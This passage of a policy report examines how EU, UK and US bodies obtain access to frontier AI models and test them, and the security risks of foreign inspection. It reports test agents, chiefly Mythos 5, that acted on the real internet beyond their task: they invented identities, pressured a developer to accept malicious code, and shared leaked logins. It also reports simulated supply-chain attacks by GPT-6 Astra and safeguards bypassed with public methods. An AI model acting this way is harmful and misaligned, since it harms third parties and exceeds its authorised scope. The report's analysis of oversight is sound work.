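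Scannell's reading seems stronger for a model that never reaches the European market. The Commission has a better case if the lab later sells the model in Europe, because the Commission can then ask how the lab controlled the risks during development. Its case is better still if the model was already on sale at the time of the test, since the exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market.

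OpenAI would have another possible defence against a fine. The attack took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun. Those powers began on 2 August, and a court might not accept a penalty for conduct that the Commission had no power to punish at the time. This defence will not apply to any future escape.

The AI Office can still ask both labs how they secure and monitor the other models they sell in Europe. The dispute matters more for the strongest penalties, because a company facing a large fine would have good reason to go to court. It also matters for models that labs use only internally, like the one in the Medicare breach. If courts reject the Commission's reading, EU law could have the same gap as Australia's.

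### ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

While the Commission was waiting for its powers, it was trying to obtain models for Europe's cyber defence. European officials wanted defenders to have Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's most capable models before attackers did.

In May 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while discussions with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to the American radio station KFGO. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and member states to promote the offer. By June, Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. A U.S. export directive interrupted foreign access that month. The U.S. government had lifted the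 restrictions by 14 July, when members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about American control over access, as White reported for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After months of talks, ENISA obtained Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

ENISA's staff can use these models to look for weaknesses in European software, and may learn a good deal about what the models can do. The agency already supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

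This is still not a regulatory audit, because ENISA received the models by agreement with the companies and has no power under Articles 91 to 93 to demand documents, set the terms of a test or order changes. An agency that depends on a company's goodwill for a valuable tool may also be reluctant to criticise that company.

The legal powers cannot replace the talks, either. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory from August "where necessary", but Article 92 lets the Commission demand it only to check compliance or investigate systemic risk. The Commission couldn't use an evaluation as a pretext for obtaining a model to defend government networks, so European agencies still have to negotiate for that like any other customer.

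### Staff and computing power

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The Next Web put the enforcement unit at 36 people in late July, and AP reported at the end of that month that the office was adding 38. These counts may overlap. Even if all 38 joined the 40 already working on safety, only 78 people would oversee about 10 frontier developers and any smaller companies whose models raised concerns.

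That is probably enough to read documents and ask informed questions, but it seems too little to run several deep evaluations at once. Virkkunen acknowledged that assessing the models was getting harder and required great expertise and enough time.

The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler, and can draw on the Scientific Panel, whose members come mostly from universities and have signed confidentiality declarations. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents and how well people can still monitor new models. The office has also put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical assistance. One part covers the safety and security of AI agents, according to the Commission's guidance on the Act.

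Plans for permanent test facilities are less definite. The Act requires the Commission to designate at least one "testing support structure", which can provide independent technical advice, but the structure does not have to be a new laboratory with its own computers. When Virkkunen presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI in July, she stressed the need to "harness and focus existing capabilities", in the words of the European Commission (2026).

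Computing power may be less of an obstacle than staff. If evaluators use a model on the lab's own servers, the lab supplies most of the computing power, and the implementing regulation lets the Commission specify how much capacity it needs. To run the weights in Europe, the Commission would need far more hardware of its own. Public supercomputers could probably run them. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, but it is a shared scientific machine that was not designed to protect a frontier model from state-backed thieves.

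Campaigners want the EU to check more for itself. In an open letter to European leaders, summarised in Uuk's newsletter, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The think tanks favour strict regulation, but their description of the problem matches the Commission's experience in November, when it had to ask two companies how many of their agents had escaped.

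## What has Britain's AI Security Institute been allowed to test?

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's power to demand access to a frontier model, but its government set up UK AISI in 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit. The institute has evaluated frontier models since November of that year, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the exchange. Under this approach a medical regulator might examine an AI tool that reads X-rays, but nobody has a legal duty to test the general-purpose model underneath it before release, and UK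 AISI can do so only if the lab agrees.

### What do the labs agree to?

At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The agreement set no penalties, and companies were slow to act on it. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading lab that had given the institute any access before a release. By the end of that year, UK AISI and its American counterpart, which later became CAISI, had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American team used methods that were already public to get past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

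The full testing agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders must infer the terms from how the AI Security Institute works. The institute's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions" for cyber tests, in which testers have black-box access to a model that can reach the open internet and has some of its safety filters turned off.

Labs sometimes give the institute more access. The institute tried to get ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to help with biological weapons, and in September 2025 OpenAI said it had shared prototypes of its safeguards, a version of the model without refusal training and some of the internal reasoning of its monitoring system. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI said some of them led to engineering fixes. Anthropic published a similar account that month. One attack that government testers found worked on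 so many kinds of dangerous request that Anthropic restructured its safeguards.

These are the clearest documented changes resulting from the institute's work, though the companies themselves reported them. Neither company appears to have publicly linked a particular change to the 2026 network-attack tests.

It is less clear who decides what the public may read. The institute publishes some findings itself, and labs summarise others in the reports they issue with new models. Labs seem unlikely to have a general veto over unwelcome results, because the institute has publicly described misbehaviour by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a veto would make the published record a poor guide to what the testers had found. Ministers also have some influence, since the institute is part of the government. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked it to publish its letter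 briefing him on AI risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### Simulated attacks on company networks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it was too powerful for general release. Companies have commercial reasons to describe their products that way, so an independent test was useful. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI was the only non-American government organisation to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

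Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

Because each exercise tests one skill and a real intruder has to combine many, the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Attacking it requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours.

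Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Results were still improving at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in other ways. The network had no active defenders or security software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system like those in power plants, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment. From these tests, the institute could tell that the model was able to take over a small, weakly defended network on its own, but not whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

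In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, chance alone would give the newer version a lead at least this large nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally good. Its 3 successes in 10 attempts at the industrial simulation, which no model had completed before, are better evidence of progress. Only a month had passed and the model's name had not changed, so a foreign government that relies on a test needs to know exactly which version the testers had.

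OpenAI gave the institute access to GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. This time the testers also looked at what the model did without being asked. They ran it in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assigned task, planting malicious code in software that other people would install. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). UK AISI published the figures on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

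### The July incident

Two months earlier, agents that UK AISI was testing had attacked real people and organisations. The institute had given several models a cybersecurity challenge and access to the open internet. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Investigators found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet.

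iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gives a count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had tested seven models in all. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented online identities and pressed a software developer to accept malicious code. The developer refused, and the institute said it had found no resulting harm.

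The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published a report a week later. OpenAI, by comparison, took about 30 days after discovering the Medicare breach to tell Australia about it. But the institute had started its runs on 25 July, so some of the agents may have been active for days before anybody noticed. It is now adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, which an organisation that tests dangerous models on the open internet should arguably have had already. It has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of older tests.

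The institute's researchers then investigated why the agents had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the original test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

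This affects how much weight to give simulated tests like the one on Astra. A lab could dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation by arguing that the model had correctly concluded that nobody was at risk. In July, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded the same about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's written reasoning mentions a simulation.

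### What can 122 runs show?

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions would probably lie between about 4% and 15%. But they were not fully independent, because one Mythos 5 agent left its login details in a public place so that other agents on the same test could use them. The 8% also combines seven models, only two of which misbehaved, so it isn't the rate for any one model. It also doesn't apply to ordinary customers, who use models with the filters on.

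Even so, 10 runs with unsanctioned actions are enough to prove that the behaviour happens. A clean result would have been harder to interpret. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of 122 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)^122, which is about 5% when *p* is 2.5%. A clean result would therefore have ruled out rates above roughly 2.5% at 95% confidence, but it could easily have missed a lower rate. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit.

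| Runs, all of them clean | Highest true rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 122 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(For 10 runs the shortcut is too rough, so the table gives the exact figure.)

An incident rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 incidents in a million tasks. To rule out a higher rate, testers would need about 3,000 runs without an incident. In the July test, they completed 122 runs in four days. At that pace, 3,000 runs would take more than three months, although extra computers would shorten the time. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is often enough time to show that a model can do something dangerous, but rarely enough to show that a dangerous behaviour is very unlikely.

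### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme, without first giving the model to UK AISI. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister had told the House of Lords as recently as June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

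The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was the first company to keep a major model from the institute before launch, according to the same report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

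Anthropic did not explain its decision. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the company had announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the U.S. government to widen access.

Later that month the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute could still test many of the most important new models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

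The dispute also involved the U.S. government. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the U.S. government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story was carried by Business Standard. The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received them. A senior U.S. official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The U.S. government has not published the framework for these reviews.

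Politico describes a request to wait, which is milder than a ban. It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did, but Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. LBC, also citing the Telegraph, attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

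On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", The Indian Express reported. He did not name the other models. Argon is a Google model, and the reported request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing Argon did not prove that the institute had regained the access it had lost. Google had announced Argon on 30 September, so at least some of the testing took place after the announcement.

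By the end of November, nobody had publicly confirmed that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. The study it published on 23 October covered the older Mythos 5. On 30 November Burnham asked the labs to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but the government's account of his remarks does not mention Mythos 5.1. Even if Anthropic supplied the model on the day of Narayan's announcement, its partners had by then been using it for six weeks. A test that late can still inform the British government but cannot influence the decision to release the model.

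### What is voluntary access worth when Washington can end it?

Voluntary access has produced a lot of useful evidence. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement, months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act against labs. Labs may also be more open with testers who cannot fine them. OpenAI had good reason to show the institute its unfinished safeguards in 2025, because the institute could find faults before criminals did and could not punish the company for them.

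The evidence has also influenced ministers. In its November letter to Burnham, the institute warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and might be inadequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Without its own testers, the government would have had to rely on the labs or other countries for this judgment.

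But the arrangement works only while both the lab and the U.S. government allow it. In September a request from one White House office put early access to the two companies' new models in doubt, and Britain had no law to invoke. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

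A British testing law would protect the institute better against an uncooperative company than against the U.S. government. Parliament could make a test by the institute a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, so a lab that wanted British customers would have to cooperate. Such a law would probably not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in Britain. If the U.S. government forbade a lab to share a model that British law required it to submit, the lab would have to break one country's law or stop selling the model in Britain.

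Britain can offer Washington a capable testing body in return. The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In November the centre, recently renamed CAISI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. These limits give the labs and American officials a practical reason to let UK AISI work. They also make a rule that the United States must test first more disruptive, because a small American team could hold up the larger British one.

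Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into a group of programmes that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government's announcement doesn't give the institute's share.

The institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to models, so it has an incentive not to annoy them, which might also affect what it is willing to publish. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the institute reported on Mythos 5's behaviour in the July incident, but there is no evidence that the two events were connected. Anthropic kept the model from every organisation outside the United States, which suggests that it was not punishing the institute. The institute still published its more detailed study of Mythos 5 in October, less than two weeks after the American reversal. On this record it looks reasonably independent, although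 outsiders cannot know what it has chosen not to publish.

Personal ties raise a related concern. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a state research-funding agency, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Clifford had helped organise the Bletchley summit. Her questions were about ARIA, but the government's relations with Anthropic also affect how far foreigners will trust UK AISI's findings.

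Parliament has had trouble overseeing the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until that week, when the institute proposed a date on which members would be away. This may have been only poor scheduling, but questions from members of parliament are one of the few ways to hold the institute to account, because no statute sets out its duties and the public cannot read the full agreements under which it works.

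Britain would probably benefit most from a written agreement with Washington that limits how long an American review can delay British testing. If the limit were two weeks, and labs scheduled their releases to leave time for both tests, UK AISI could still report a serious problem before a model went on sale. The United States would still see the model first, and British testing would no longer depend on a minister persuading the White House each time.

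## What could go wrong for U.S. security if foreigners inspect the models?

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until the U.S. government had tested them, because it wanted time to secure American systems. Foreign inspection raises other security concerns, which depend on what the inspector can access. A tester who can only send prompts to a model has little chance of stealing its weights, but might be able to use it for hacking.

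| Feared harm | Least access needed | Public evidence by November 2026 | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | White-box, if the tester gets a copy or a direct connection to the files | Two models leaked after developers shared copies; no known leak by a government tester | Keep the weights on the lab's servers |
| Trade secrets reaching foreign competitors | Internal documents or conversations with staff | A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023; no known leak by an auditor | Show auditors only what their question requires |
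| Leaked test results or ways around safeguards | Black-box | No known leak by a foreign government tester | Tell the lab first and publish after a fix |
| Exposure of classified uses | On-site access to staff and records | No known case | Keep classified work out of the audit |
| An accident during a test | Black-box with safeguards off, plus an internet connection | UK AISI's July incident | A sealed network and live monitoring |
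| A hacking tool for a foreign state | Black-box with safeguards off | Outsiders used Mythos through a contractor's access; no known attack | Temporary accounts and activity logs |
| Early knowledge of unfixed flaws | Black-box with safeguards off | Mythos found flaws in classified U.S. systems during an American test; no known misuse by a foreign tester | A short American head start and a duty to report flaws |

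### Weights and trade secrets

By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Both leaks came after the developer chose to share the weights. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither leak involved a government inspector, but they show why a lab would be reluctant to send anyone a copy of its weights.

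An auditor can do white-box tests without having a copy of the model's weights. RAND recommends that even authorised users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A lab can also limit how fast data leaves the servers, since a thief would need to move terabytes. Some experts interviewed by RAND thought this limit extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

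Black-box access also gives away information about a model. A competitor can train its own model on the answers (distillation), and researchers have recovered a small part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way. Once a model is on sale, a black-box tester adds little risk because paying customers can try the same methods. Before release, though, the tester may be one of the few outsiders who can try them.

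Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal a lab's trade secrets. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people see all of it. For example, an auditor checking who can access the weights needs the access logs but not the training methods. It is harder to limit what an auditor sees when checking whether a company has hidden a training run, because the auditor has to look across the whole company.

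The fear that inspections could help a competitor is most reasonable when the inspecting country has its own developer, as France does with Mistral. Britain is unusual because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and many of the company's secrets are presumably already there.

### How well do labs protect their weights now?

RAND's 2024 report grades security by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. The grades draw on interviews with about 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal model weights, from tricking employees to armed break-ins.

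| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed hackers in most of their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

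RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It offered the levels as a guide, so no lab can be certified against them.

No lab appears to have published an outside auditor's finding of its security level (SL). Anthropic has described itself as well protected against "organized cybercrime groups" and "corporate espionage teams", according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. That roughly matches SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended protection at about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but this does not show what protection the company has in place.

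Outsiders have made their own estimates of the labs' security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at about SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most labs at SL2 or SL3 and suggests that SL5 could take five years of research. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave only a personal estimate because the information was not public. If these estimates are about right, the labs can stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency.

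A state that wants the weights could steal them without a foreign tester, but a tester matters more as a lab's own security improves. In an invented example, a lab has a 20% chance of losing its weights to hackers in a given year, and a foreign tester adds a separate 2% chance. The total is 21.6%, so the tester makes little difference. If the lab improves its security until the risk from hackers is only 1%, the total is about 3%, and the tester accounts for most of it.

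RAND also warns that good protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. It cites hackers based in China who used a login stolen from a subcontractor to take tens of millions of background-check records from the U.S. Office of Personnel Management. Any outsider with a login creates this risk, whatever their nationality. A foreign government might also order its testers to share what they learn, and American courts would have difficulty punishing those testers.

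The risk a foreign tester adds depends mostly on where the work happens. A tester who works through an interface on the lab's servers probably adds little risk to the weights. If a foreign institute takes a copy of the weights, they are only as safe as the institute's computers.

### Leaked findings, classified work and accidents

A tester with black-box access can find a reliable way around a model's safeguards, which criminals would value. UK AISI has found several and reported them privately to the companies. Such a finding can hurt a lab even if criminals never see it. Anthropic believes that the U.S. government cut off foreign access to its models in June after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). A lab will therefore want to know who else in a foreign government can read the tester's reports.

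Foreign inspectors could learn about classified uses of a model mainly through full audits. In spring 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies to use their models on its classified networks (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*). Testers of a model's public version would not see that work, but an auditor who read contracts or interviewed staff might learn what the military was doing. A lab could exclude this material from the audit, or American auditors with security clearances could review it. If the lab excluded it, nobody outside the U.S. government could confirm that the lab followed its safety policies with military customers.

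Accidents are the only harm in the table that a foreign tester is publicly known to have caused. In July, agents under test at UK AISI attacked people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour as severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). But American labs have had similar accidents. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Excluding foreigners would not solve this problem, and both foreign and American testers need better isolation and monitoring.

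### Hacking tools and unfixed flaws

CAISI told Reuters that developers frequently give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Such a version would also help a government carry out an attack. Britain and several other American allies have units that hack foreign networks, and officials there could in principle pass them a test account. There is no public evidence that any government has done so.

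A breach in April 2026 shows how access can spread. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used the job to get access to Mythos and then let colleagues use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that works for AI developers. It reportedly used the model only for simple tasks such as building websites, to avoid attracting attention.

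Temporary accounts and careful logs would make such misuse harder, so an American lab could reasonably object if the European Commission used its power to have logging switched off while it tested a model that can break into computer networks.

#### Why the order of access matters

The administration's best argument is that some models find serious flaws in software used worldwide, so whoever gets the model first can either repair the flaws or exploit them. In the first month of testing, about 50 organisations with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown serious flaws, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). They found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

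American intelligence agencies also tried Mythos on their own systems. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". But an unnamed official said that Mythos had found some flaws within hours and had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Both accounts appear in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

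Suppose a new model can find a flaw in software that American power companies use. Until the software's maker writes a fix and the companies install it, anyone else with the model could find the same flaw and use it to attack them. A foreign tester could find the flaw without access to American networks, by studying a copy of the software in its own laboratory. American defenders therefore want to use the model first. The executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", while an earlier version asked for 90 days.

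The argument also applies to friendly governments. Intelligence agencies, including America's, sometimes keep flaws secret so that they can use them for spying. A hostile state may also have hacked an ally's network. If each of 10 governments had a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous finding, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. With 30 governments it would be about 26%. (The 1% is only for illustration, and the calculation assumes that the risks are independent.)

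This is a strong argument for letting the United States go first, but it supports a delay of weeks, not permanent exclusion. The head start is useful only until adversaries have similar models. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put China about six months behind in frontier AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. If he was right, allies who waited 30 days would still have about five months to repair their systems, while a six-month wait would leave them almost no head start.

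The gap might not last long. *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading labs, argues that Mythos continued a long-term trend. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on one software engineering test would reach 87% in early 2026, and Mythos scored 93%. That test measures programming rather than hacking, so it is only indirect evidence of how soon others will catch up.

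The order of access in June was rather haphazard. Anthropic gave Mythos to ENISA at the start of the month. DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that CISA, the main American agency for civilian cyber defence, got full access about a week later and still lacked clear guidance from the White House. Other parts of the U.S. government already had the model, so ENISA was not ahead of Washington as a whole. Later that month, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the standards for access as fragmented and ad hoc.

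A head start also helps defenders only to the extent that they use it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that governments were "buying time", and that AI had exposed old security problems rather than created new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

### What does exclusion cost?

Allies run much of the same software as the United States, so they benefit from some American testing without having the model themselves. When Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, users everywhere could install the repaired version. But American companies have little reason to check software written for a European tax office. Virkkunen told Bloomberg that Europe needed the models to find weaknesses in its own technology supply chains. Attackers can also study a published fix to learn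 where the flaw was, so anyone who is slow to update may be in more danger than before.

Flaws in an ally's software can also hurt Americans. The NotPetya attack of 2017 began with a Ukrainian accounting program and spread to companies around the world, including the American drugmaker Merck. RAND cites an estimate that the attack cost more than $10 billion in total.

Keeping foreign testers out also means fewer people look for faults in the models. The United States would still have its own testers, as CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but a foreign team may try attacks that the Americans did not think of. UK AISI's findings led both OpenAI and Anthropic to change their safeguards, which protected American users too.

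Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues that as many defenders as possible should have these tools, even if some criminals get them too. It cites the success of open-source software and of companies that pay outsiders to report flaws. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a model can find thousands of flaws and write the code to exploit them, while an outsider's report usually covers one.

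#### Reactions to the June cut-off

In June 2026 the administration barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. The White House said it was balancing innovation with the security of the United States and its allies.

Most documented reactions were statements. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that it was "never a good idea to have one option". Virkkunen called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. The research firm Gartner told its clients that this was the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and probably not the last. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the decision showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own programme to promote AI exports. Axios' *Trump's AI export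 strategy runs into Trump's export controls* reports his comments and an industry source's prediction that foreign customers would be less willing to commit to American AI.

There is much less evidence that governments changed what they bought or did. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 "sovereign" AI projects, meaning AI under their own control. He wrote less than three weeks after the cut-off, so it cannot have caused most of these projects. The EU had also launched its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology before it.

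No government appears to have publicly cancelled a contract with an American lab over the June decision. The EU raised the ban during a senior official's visit to Washington that month, and ENISA later obtained newer American models. European officials talked about independence while negotiating for more access to American AI.

This may be because they had few alternatives. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models could be an attractive backup for some uses, especially models that anyone can download. But he thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI, suggested the cut-off might not happen again.

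The effects of the June cut-off could still take years to appear. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013, the Obama administration declassified information and added safeguards, but distrust persisted. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States, one in 2015 and the other in 2020, yet European customers kept relying heavily on American cloud companies. If the cut-off follows the same pattern, the United States may face new legal barriers in Europe long before it loses many customers there.

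## What can Washington do to permit or block foreign access?

The United States has no law specifically governing foreign audits of AI models. When it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on export-control law, which mainly covers goods, software and technical know-how that leave the country. The government can also classify information, negotiate trade agreements and threaten tariffs against countries whose digital rules it opposes.

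### When is an audit an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Sending or taking a covered item out of the United States is an export, whether it goes by ship or by email. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export," which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Permanent U.S. residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule. A release can happen in conversation, so an interview with an engineer might count as one.

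Many exports need no licence. Whether one is required depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose. The rules also exempt published material, so a foreign institute can normally study a model that anyone can download.

| What a British tester does | Is it an export? | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a model over the internet from London | Probably not | Normally no, but the June 2026 directive required one |
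| Uses the same model in a San Francisco office | Probably not, if the tester sees only its answers | Normally no, but the June 2026 directive required one |
| Studies the weights or training methods in that office | Probably a deemed export | Only if BIS controls that material for Britain |
| Receives a copy of the weights in London | Almost certainly | Probably not since November 2026, unless BIS orders otherwise |

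BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's article *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The advice seems to cover a tester in London who sends prompts to a model in California.

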